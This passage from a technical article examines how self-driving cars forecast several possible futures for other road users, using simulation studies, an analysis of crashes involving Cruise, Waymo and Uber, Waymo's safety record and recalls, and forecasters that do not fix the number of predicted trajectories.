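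In the merging tests, the planner that had to find one plan that worked for all five futures never collided, but it abandoned 14 merges. In a 2025 test at an intersection with 12 other road users, a similar planner got stuck at the entrance. By contrast, planning for only the most likely future gave the highest average speed in *RACP*'s simulated T-junction.

Sudden braking can itself cause a crash. According to a chronology published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test vehicle in April 2024 when the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside.

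### Replanning and stopping distance

A common reply is that a missing future matters little because the car forecasts and plans again many times a second. When the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the next forecast will include the movement, and the car will brake.

This is right if the car is still far enough away. The distance it needs is the distance covered before the brakes act, plus the braking distance:

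$$d = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At a speed $v$ of 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking $b$ of 6 m/s², the car travels 5 metres before it starts braking and another 8.3 metres before it stops, about 13 metres in total. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 20 metres away, replanning prevents the collision even though the earlier forecasts were wrong. If the car is 10 metres away, it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h.

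The limit rises steeply with speed:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.1 m | 4.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m | 8.3 m | 13.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.0 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |

Planning more often barely shortens these distances. A car that replans 20 times a second instead of 10 reacts at most 0.05 seconds sooner, which saves at most half a metre at 10 m/s. Slowing down in advance saves much more. A car that has already slowed to 7 m/s needs only 7.6 metres to stop, so it would stop more than 2 metres short of the pedestrian that the faster car hits. But the planner has a reason to slow down in advance only if its predicted futures include the pedestrian stepping into the road.

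Bouzidi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At the intersection, the planner with a single predicted future replanned in time to avoid a collision, but had to make an emergency stop. In the merges, the same planner collided six times even though it replanned throughout.

A planner can also lose options while it waits for more information. In one of the 2025 scenes, the software estimated that it would need 1.7 seconds to tell which future was coming, but the car could keep both of its preferred responses open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced one of them with a slower response so that it could keep two options open for longer. A version without this check failed to cross safely.

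Replanning also depends on the new forecast being better than the old one. Until the pedestrian moves, the network receives nearly the same input each time and may leave out the same future again. In Hugenholtz's test, AgentFormer's predictions sometimes still omitted the order in which the two vehicles actually went, even at the last moment when either could have gone first.

Few studies test forecasts under repeated replanning. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports that no benchmark was known to do so for unconditional forecasts with several trajectories, and introduces one with a range of replanning intervals. The benchmark uses forecasts of the ego vehicle's motion, while the surrounding traffic follows a recording, so it can show how errors in the car's own path build up but not what happens when a forecast omits another driver's behaviour.

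### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether forecasters with lower errors on the usual measures produce safer driving, as they should if those measures capture what planners need. They connected eight forecasters to two planners in a driving simulator and scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness. They measured safety by how often the ego vehicle came within 1 metre of another road user, because one of the planners rarely caused collisions.

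The average error on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. The more sophisticated planner tended to drive slightly better with forecasters that had larger errors, though the team did not consider this a real effect. Scoring only the closest of six predicted trajectories gave an error that correlated better with the driving score, but not well enough to be a reliable measure.

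Forecast error measured while the car was driving on those forecasts matched the driving score much better than error measured on recordings. In a recording, the other drivers respond to the original car, but in the simulator they respond to the ego vehicle. Its actions depend on the forecasts, so each forecaster faces different traffic. Tran and colleagues attribute 70% to 77% of the mismatch between error on recordings and driving performance to this difference.

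Computing time also mattered. In the next table, higher driving scores are better, and the last column shows the results when the planner had 30 times as long to compute.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| HiVT, a neural network with several trajectories | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.753 |
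| Nearest neighbours, several trajectories | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.692 |

The two simplest forecasters predict only one future and still had the highest scores in real time. This counts against the claim that more futures always mean better driving, but it doesn't show that one future is enough, because the forecasters differ in many other ways and the score combines safety with speed and comfort.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 9,059 scenarios based on nuScenes. Their planner received six predicted trajectories per agent from MTR, AutoBot or Wayformer. Lower error for the closest trajectory was associated with slightly worse overall driving (correlations between −0.34 and −0.39). The error had almost no correlation with collisions (0.02 to 0.11).

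Lower errors also went with slower progress. One likely reason is that a car in a queue is easy to predict and makes little progress, so the same scenes produce low errors and low driving scores. These figures do not mean that accurate forecasts make a car drive badly.

Da and colleagues argue that a forecaster needs variety at intersections and accuracy on simple roads. They measure variety by the area over which the predicted positions spread, then combine it with accuracy according to a separate network's estimate of how critical the scene is. The combined score correlated positively with driving performance for all three forecasters, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.27. The positive sign is an improvement, but the score explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving performance.

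Variety alone did not reliably predict driving performance, with a correlation of 0.61 for AutoBot and −0.59 for both MTR and Wayformer. An area measure is high for any wide spread of trajectories, including implausible ones, even if they omit the behaviour that would change the planner's decision.

Studies from 2026 find a similar mismatch for the ego vehicle's own plans. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compared an end-to-end system's plans with a human driver's path. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres away) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres). Most of the problems were in the middle of the planned paths, which endpoint error does not measure.

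*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planning methods on NAVSIM, where traffic does not react, and on Bench2Drive, where the software drives in a simulator. The overall scores ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. NAVSIM's collision score alone was a much weaker predictor of the Bench2Drive result, with a correlation of 0.45, which is too low to distinguish from chance with eight methods.

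Forecasts can still help an end-to-end planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) extends VAD, an end-to-end system, with a stage that generates several alternative plans and discards any that come too close to the predicted positions of other agents. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, even though the car completed 28% more of the route distance. The new stage also came with a different braking rule and a speed limit based on measured distances, so the forecasts may not explain the whole improvement. This kind of clearance check cannot reject a plan for conflicting with a movement missing from the forecast.

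None of these studies deletes one plausible future and counts the additional collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues' merges come closest, but the drivers are simulated and there are few collisions.

### Forecasts in 2026 driving systems

Developers' own documents show that explicit forecasts are still in use, though the line between forecasting and planning has become less clear.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, keeps prediction and planning separate. Its safety case description (Zoox, 2026) lists them as two of five software functions, alongside localisation, perception and control. An independent collision check with its own perception can also intervene. An earlier Amazon Science article, *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, gives a forecast horizon of up to 8 seconds. The forecasts directly affect the car's path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*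 concerns a fault in which the vehicle could plan around an overconfident and wrong prediction of another car's movement.

Waymo's design is more integrated. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a single component, the World Decoder, that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the ego vehicle. A slide on the same model in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "driving actions" and "agent predictions" side by side as outputs. This confirms that the model makes forecasts, but not that a separate planner receives them as a list. Neither document gives a number of futures.

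The news site Understanding AI concluded from the 2025 post that Waymo trains its fleet's model end to end, as Tesla does. Waymo rejects what it calls pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's head of onboard software warned of the risks of competitors' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view.

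According to Aurora's *AI Alignment*, the planner in the company's self-driving lorries proposes many possible behaviours for the lorry and ranks them. Proposing many behaviours does not make up for a missing forecast, because the planner may favour one that is dangerous only in the future that was not predicted.

The documents therefore support the claim that commercial systems still forecast other road users explicitly, but not that their planners receive three or six trajectories per agent. The evidence for that second claim comes from the research planners and a single sentence about industrial practice from Zhou and colleagues.

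A system without an explicit list of predicted futures can also fail to allow for what another driver might do, and the cause is then harder to find. Aurora's *AI Transparency* gives this difficulty as a reason to keep internal predictions that engineers can inspect. After a mistake, they can check whether the software failed to detect a traffic light, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver or chose the wrong response to a correct prediction.

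## Crashes in which the predicted motion was wrong

US authorities have published documents on several crashes in which a self-driving car wrongly predicted how another road user would move. Four of these crashes, from 2018 to 2023, come with enough detail to look for the source of the error. There are four candidates:

- a missing future, if the software did not predict the behaviour that happened;
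- a wrong probability, if it predicted the behaviour but considered it too unlikely;
- a wrong object model, if it misjudged what the object was or how such an object moves;
- a late reaction, if it responded when there was no longer room to stop.

These can occur together. A wrong object model, for example, can be the reason that a future is missing.

### An oncoming car in a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn. The other driver instead left the turn lane, went straight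 and hit the right rear side of the Cruise car.

A safety feature called the reflexive planner triggered the braking. It brakes hard when the software calculates that hard braking is necessary to avoid a severe front-end collision. The planner relied on the prediction of a right turn, so it could not protect the car if that prediction was wrong.

Cruise wrote that the software had to decide between two risk scenarios and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. This suggests that the software predicted both futures but assigned them the wrong probabilities. But Cruise did not publish the predicted futures or their probabilities, so the straight path may not have been among them.

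If the predictions had included both futures, the car could have braked even while rating the right turn less likely. Suppose that continuing leads to a front-end collision, with a penalty of 900, if the other car turns right, and that braking leads to a collision with the rear side, with a penalty of 300, if it goes straight. A planner that minimises the expected penalty then brakes whenever the probability of a right turn is above 25%.

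Although the lane suggested a right turn, the speed was evidence against one. On a curve with a radius of 15 metres, a car at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. To turn at 15 mph, the driver would first have to brake firmly for about 23 metres. Cruise did not give the distance between the cars, so the driver may still have had room to brake when the software made its prediction.

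The police report named the other vehicle as the "party at most fault" because of its speed in the right-turn lane. A forecaster still has to allow for drivers who break the rules, as this one did.

Cruise reported only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Because this is a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 22,000 turns. Few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a turn lane, so the count does not show how reliably the software handled that situation.

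After the crash, Cruise suspended these turns and reduced the area where its cars drove. On 6 July it installed new software on all 80 affected vehicles. The company said that the update improved predictions in similar conditions, and that with it the car would have taken a path that avoided the collision.

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes the danger as a rear-end collision with a road user following closely. Unexpected braking can have many causes, so this recall is not evidence that wrong forecasts caused the braking.

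### Two collisions with one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

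Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the fault to an unusual situation in which the wheels at the back of the towed vehicle were turned, so the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the truck. In that case, the software might predict the towed vehicle's motion incorrectly.

Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but its description suggests that the software used the wrong model of the towed pickup. Software that models a towed vehicle as lining up behind the vehicle towing it would predict that the pickup was about to leave the Waymo car's lane. Software that predicts motion in the direction a vehicle's body points could make a similar mistake. For a vehicle travelling along the road at 10 m/s with its body at 20 degrees to the road, it would predict a sideways movement of 3.4 metres in one second, about the width of a lane, even though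 the vehicle was not moving sideways.

The pickup was in view and moving in roughly the same direction as the cars, but replanning did not prevent the collisions, probably because each new forecast repeated the same assumption. The second collision also shows a risk specific to fleets, because the Waymo cars shared the same software, while two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently.

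Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare. It began updating its cars on 20 December and had finished all 444 by 12 January 2024.

### A bus with its front half out of sight

Cruise's collision with a San Francisco bus on 23 March 2023 involved a much more ordinary movement. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection, and it was pulling out from a stop ahead of the Cruise car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence:

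1. The software detected both sections of the bus.
2. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section from the car's sensors.
3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car began to brake too late and ran into the back of the bus.

The Robot Report put the impact speed at about 10 mph. The collision caused moderate damage to the Cruise car but no injuries, according to Claims Journal (2023).

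Buses often slow down in traffic. The main error was again in the object model. The software based its forecast for the visible rear section of the bus on a front section it could no longer detect, so it reacted late. A simpler model that treated the rear section as a separate vehicle might have done better here, since that section's speed showed that the bus was slowing. On a bend, however, linking the sections is useful because the rear follows the front.

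Cruise traced the fault to software it had released on 12 January 2023. It updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

### The pedestrian death in Tempe

The best documented of the four crashes is the only fatal one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving group hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, HAR-19/03).

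The software generated several possible trajectories for each object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then assigned it a typical goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to produce the trajectories.

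Three rules made it hard to predict a crossing in the middle of the block:

- When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.
- An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could predict a crossing from the person's measured movement, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

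It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The table shows the main changes in the last six seconds.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
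| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of predictions that left out what actually happened. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but none of the recorded predictions had her walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

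The software failed to predict the woman's path because its model of the object was wrong, and its emergency rules then delayed the reaction further. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. If braking within the set limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

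An earlier correct prediction would have left the car enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 m/s. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, and with a delay of half a second, the car could have stopped in about 52 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left, and the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum.

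The forecast was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

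Uber later added crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals its software could predict for pedestrians. The software also began to keep an object's earlier positions after a change of classification, and it no longer held back emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version identified the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted the crossing, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Because the newer version also recognised her as a pedestrian from the start, the simulation does not show how much the change in prediction rules contributed.

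### Whether a larger K would have helped

The recall reports on the June 2022 crash and the Phoenix collisions do not disclose K, so they show the harm of wrong predictions but not whether a fixed K contributed. Cruise's report on the bus does not give K either, and the NTSB describes "multiple possible trajectories" without saying how many.

The evidence still allows a rough judgement of whether more components could have prevented each crash.

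| Crash | Likely source of the error | Would a larger K have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Wrong probability, or possibly a missing future | Only if the straight path was missing for lack of a component |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Wrong object model | Probably not, if every trajectory relied on the same assumption |
| Cruise, bus | Wrong object model, then a late reaction | Probably not, because the software misjudged what the bus was already doing |
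| Uber, pedestrian | Wrong object model and missing future, then a late reaction | No, because the rules did not produce a crossing for an object with that classification |

In the Tempe crash, engineers had written the rules that assigned goals, and those rules left out the crossing. The crash therefore doesn't fit neatly into the four causes of an unmodelled future, which are a small K, collapse, pruning and gaps in the training data. More training examples of pedestrians crossing mid-block would not have changed a rule that ignored past positions.

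Four crashes are too few to show how often each kind of error occurs. The NTSB, an independent agency, had access to the recorded data and published a timeline, but Cruise and Waymo reported on their own recalls and had an interest in presenting the events as rare. Their recall reports cover only errors that led to a collision.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo calculates that, despite errors like these, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes. The comparison covers the 271.3 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

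| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

The difference is greatest at intersections, where forecasting other drivers matters most, and smallest for front-to-rear crashes. Needless braking could contribute to front-to-rear crashes, but the figures combine those in which the Waymo car was hit with those in which it hit another vehicle.

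The human crash rate depends partly on an estimate. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result with older data from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of a kind that people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample there was small.

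These figures are strong evidence that imperfect forecasts do not make a self-driving car more dangerous than a human driver. But they are weak evidence of how good the forecasts are, because they measure the whole system. A self-driving car avoids crashes caused by drunk or tired driving, so it could have fewer crashes than people do even if it predicted other drivers less well. The Phoenix collisions would not appear in the injury figures, since nobody was hurt. The comparison also cannot show whether a different way of choosing K would prevent some of the remaining crashes.

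Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company had serious trouble in 2026.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also filed two recalls on the same day, each of which appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

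The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles for a similar problem in the summer. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter construction zones because they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had driven between the cones that marked a closed lane. The remedy improved recognition and changed the priorities, but the incidents in October and November show that it did not solve the wider problem. Neither stated cause is a wrong prediction of another road user's motion, so predicting more futures would not have addressed them.

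The second November recall concerns police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. The software apparently stopped following the instruction once the officer was hidden. The bus collision also involved a blocked view, with Cruise's software relying too heavily on assumptions about the hidden part of the bus. Waymo completed the software update for its recall on 6 November.

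Earlier in the year, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a separate recall of 3,791 vehicles that could slow down and then drive into standing water. This was also a failure to respond properly to the road itself.

In November, NHTSA was still investigating why Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it. NHTSA and the NTSB were also still investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. That case could involve a wrong prediction of a pedestrian's movement, but the investigators had not announced a cause.

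## Forecasters that do not fix the number of futures

Some forecasters have no fixed K. They may generate trajectories one after another, let the training data determine the number of components, or draw as many random samples as time allows. Others predict which parts of the road will be occupied instead of listing trajectories. All of these designs address the problem of K being too small. They differ in how much they help with collapse, pruning and gaps in the training data, and most still produce a short list because the benchmark or the planner requires one.

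### One trajectory at a time

QCNet generates all its trajectories at once, each from its own learned query, so it cannot produce more trajectories than it has queries. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ModeSeq*, removed this limit by using the same network repeatedly. For each new trajectory, the network:

1. starts from a learned list of numbers, which is the same for every trajectory;
2. combines it with its internal records of the trajectories it has already generated for this agent;
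3. adds information about the agent's past motion, the map and the neighbours;
4. stores the result, which a final step converts into a trajectory and a confidence score.

The first and second trajectories use the same starting numbers and scene, so only the stored records distinguish them in the first pass. The network makes six passes and sorts the trajectories by confidence between passes, with the most likely first.

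The order also makes a different kind of training possible. Winner-takes-all training corrects the closest trajectory, while *early-match* training corrects the first one that is close enough. On Argoverse 2, "close enough" means staying within a limit that grows steadily from zero to 2 metres over the 6 seconds. In this invented example, the recorded car went straight on:

| Order | Trajectory | Endpoint error | Winner-takes-all | Early-match |
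|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right turn | 24 m | Not corrected | Not corrected |
| 2 | Straight on | 1.1 m | Not corrected | Corrected |
| 3 | Straight on, slightly faster | 0.6 m | Corrected | Not corrected |

If both straight trajectories stay within the limit throughout, early-match training corrects the second and lowers the confidence of the third. The third can now win only when the first two miss, so over many scenes training tends to move it towards futures they don't cover, although it doesn't push the third away directly. If no trajectory is close enough, which is common early in training, the method falls back on winner-takes-all.

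Zhou and colleagues compared both ways of generating trajectories, using QCNet's scene encoder and a fifth of Waymo's training data. Every version produced six trajectories.

| Generation and training | Miss rate | Endpoint error |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, winner-takes-all | 15.4% | 1.17 m |
| All at once, winner-takes-all, other close matches left out of confidence training | 15.0% | 1.16 m |
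| In sequence, winner-takes-all | 15.0% | 1.15 m |
| In sequence, early-match | 14.6% | 1.19 m |

The full method reduced the miss rate by 0.8 percentage points, and a small change to the fixed design achieved almost half of that reduction. Without sorting between passes, the sequential version with early-match training missed 15.5% of cases, slightly more than the fixed design.

The gains were much larger for two older forecasters. The miss rate fell from 29.8% to 15.1% for Scene Transformer and from 19.1% to 14.9% for HiVT. But the new decoder also refines its trajectories over six passes, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from generating the trajectories in sequence.

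### Running past six trajectories

Because every step uses the same network, ModeSeq can run more steps to generate more trajectories. Zhou and colleagues trained it to generate six, then had it generate up to 24 without retraining, and the error of the closest trajectory kept falling. They published this result as a graph without exact figures, and they add in their later paper that the gains shrink as the number of trajectories grows.

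A longer list tends to have a lower error even if it contains no new behaviour, so this result alone doesn't prove that the extra trajectories cover new manoeuvres. A stronger test would compare them with the same number of slightly altered copies of the first six.

The extra trajectories also take time to compute. ModeSeq predicts six in 143 milliseconds, and each additional one adds about 19 milliseconds. At that rate, 24 would take nearly half a second, during which a car travelling at 10 m/s covers almost 5 metres.

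The parallel version takes only about 48 milliseconds. It generates all trajectories together, with a mask that lets each one draw only on those before it in the order. Zhou and colleagues describe it as starting from K learned queries, one for each trajectory. A seventh trajectory would need a query that training never produced, so the parallel version may be unable to extend the list. They tested longer lists by running additional decoding steps, which only the slower version has.

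Neither paper gives a rule for when to stop, so in practice an engineer still chooses the number of futures. The software could stop once the confidence scores become very low, but the scores don't have to add up to 1, so they don't show how much probability the list leaves out.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a short sequential list may be enough for a real car. ModeSeq scored 0.448 with three trajectories on Waymo's mean average precision, which rewards good ranking, while QCNet scored 0.445 with six. But ModeSeq's miss rate was much higher. The miss rate matters more for a planner that must account for unlikely behaviour.

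Sequential generation therefore helps with the problem of a small K and, to a lesser extent, with collapse. It also avoids pruning 64 candidates down to six. It cannot produce behaviour missing from the training data, and if the planner accepts only three trajectories, any after the third are discarded.

### Breaking a stick

A Dirichlet process mixture has no upper limit on its number of components. The statistical model defines an endless list of weights through a procedure known as stick-breaking. It starts with a stick of length 1, breaks off a random share as the weight of the first component, breaks a random share off what remains for the second, and so on. Mahjoub, Toghi and Fallah (2018), in *A Stochastic Hybrid Framework for Driver Behavior Modeling*, give the formulas, which look like this in the notation of the mixture formula:

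$$v_k \sim \text{Beta}(1, \alpha), \qquad \pi_k = v_k \prod_{h=1}^{k-1} (1 - v_h)$$

Here $v_k$ is the share broken off at step $k$, drawn from a beta distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1. The table shows one possible set of draws.

| Component | Share of the remaining stick | Weight | Stick left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
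| 4 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.105 |

Some of the stick always remains, so there is always room for another component. *Cluster-Aided Mobility Predictions* (2015) explains, for a model of people's movements, that the setting $\alpha$ affects how many clusters the model uses. Each break takes on average 1/(1 + α) of the remaining stick, so after five breaks an average of about 3% is left with α = 1 and about 33% with α = 4.

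When the software fits such a model, it assigns each recording either to an existing component or to a new one. The odds of choosing an existing component are proportional to the number of recordings it already has, and the odds of choosing a new one are proportional to α. The software multiplies these odds by how well each component fits the recording.

Suppose the model has grouped 100 recordings into straight paths, right turns and left turns, with α = 1, and the next recording is a U-turn. Each existing component gives the U-turn a likelihood of 0.000001, and a new component would give it 0.001 on average. The existing components together score 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, and a new one scores 1 × 0.001 = 0.001. A new component is ten times as likely as the existing ones combined, so the model will probably add one.

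The odds of adding a component fall as the dataset grows. Mahjoub and colleagues see this as a sign that the model is approaching a complete description of the driver, but it also makes rare behaviour less likely to get its own component. With a million earlier recordings instead of 100, the existing components would score 1 and a new one 0.001, so the same U-turn would almost certainly join an existing component. Likelihoods for long trajectories usually differ by far more than in this example, so a real U-turn might still get its own component, but the evidence would have to be stronger than with a smaller dataset.

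### 99 patterns on a motorway

*Modeling Multi-Vehicle Interaction Scenarios Using Gaussian Random Field* (Guo, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to recorded traffic in Los Angeles. Each observation was a frame containing the positions and velocities of all vehicles in an area at one moment. Each component was a map of typical velocities across that area, which the team modelled with a Gaussian process, which estimates smooth functions from scattered data.

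The model found 99 patterns in 1,000 frames of a motorway and 89 in 1,000 frames of an intersection. With α fixed at 1, the prior expected number of components would be only seven or eight, although the team also estimated α from the data.

The motorway has more patterns than the intersection, which is odd because all its traffic moves in one direction. Many of the 99 patterns probably differ in speed or spacing rather than in what the drivers are doing. The number of components came from the data, but it is not a count of distinct behaviours, so over-segmentation can occur here too.

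The 99 patterns also describe the whole dataset. For a new frame, the software picks one pattern and uses its average velocities to simulate how the traffic will move. This procedure would give a planner one future, unless someone extended it to use several patterns.

Mahjoub and colleagues used a related model that adds driving behaviours as new data arrive. They tested it on recordings from a connected-vehicle trial in Michigan, predicting a car's speed when 60% of its radio messages were lost. The model did better than assuming that the car kept its last reported speed, but that is a weak baseline, and they did not compare the model with one that had a fixed number of behaviours.

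Several practical difficulties probably explain why Dirichlet processes seldom appear in large neural forecasters:

- The fitting method repeatedly compares each recording with each component. Guo and colleagues ran 100 rounds on a 44-core processor, which means up to about 10 million comparisons for 1,000 frames. Waymo's training set has about 487,000 samples.
- Guo and colleagues had no clear rule for when to stop fitting.
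- A neural network learns through small, gradual corrections, whereas adding a component is an all-or-nothing change that also requires new outputs.
- A large fixed K already provides much of the benefit. According to Wu and colleagues, the designers of two forecasters with 64 initial trajectories argue that this number allows stable learning at a manageable computing cost.

These obstacles are not absolute. *A Metalearned Neural Circuit for Nonparametric Bayesian Inference* (2023) describes a recurrent neural network that learns to imitate the assignments of a Dirichlet process and can keep adding classes. However, this network sorts observations into classes, and a forecaster would also have to turn each class into a trajectory that suits the scene.

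A Dirichlet process removes the need to choose K by hand, and components without data drop out automatically. It does not help with behaviours that pruning discards or that are missing from the recordings.

### AGMA's adaptive anchors

*AGMA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pedestrian path forecaster that uses a variable number of clusters in training but a fixed number when making predictions.

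During training, the software processes recordings in small batches. It links two pedestrians if their complete paths are similar enough, according to thresholds that the network learns. Pedestrians connected by a chain of links form one cluster, so the number of clusters depends on the batch. However, a few intermediate paths can join two quite different behaviours into one cluster.

The software then transfers these clusters to a single mixture with 1,000 components, which it keeps after training. For each pedestrian, the network reweights the components according to the person's past movement, draws 20 samples and converts them into trajectories. The "adaptive" part of the finished forecaster is therefore its weights. MultiPath also adjusts its weights to the scene, but it has far fewer components.

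The next table gives the error of the closest of 20 predicted trajectories, averaged over the five scenes of ETH-UCY, a standard pedestrian dataset. The prediction horizon is 4.8 seconds.

| Forecaster | Source of variety | Average error | Endpoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUTR | Precomputed motion patterns | 0.23 m | 0.39 m |
| MGF | Clusters fixed before training | 0.21 m | 0.34 m |
| AGMA | Clusters found in each batch | 0.18 m | 0.29 m |

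AGMA did better than both forecasters with preset patterns, but the three also differ in other parts of their design. Removing the transfer step from AGMA is closer to a controlled comparison. This raised its errors to 0.20 and 0.31 metres, which suggests that the clusters help.

Li and colleagues warn that AGMA may perform much worse when people's movements depend on each other, for example when it is unclear who will yield and who will cross. A planner most needs both futures in those situations. With 1,000 components, AGMA is more likely to be limited by the 20 samples, or by a lack of information about the interaction, than by K.

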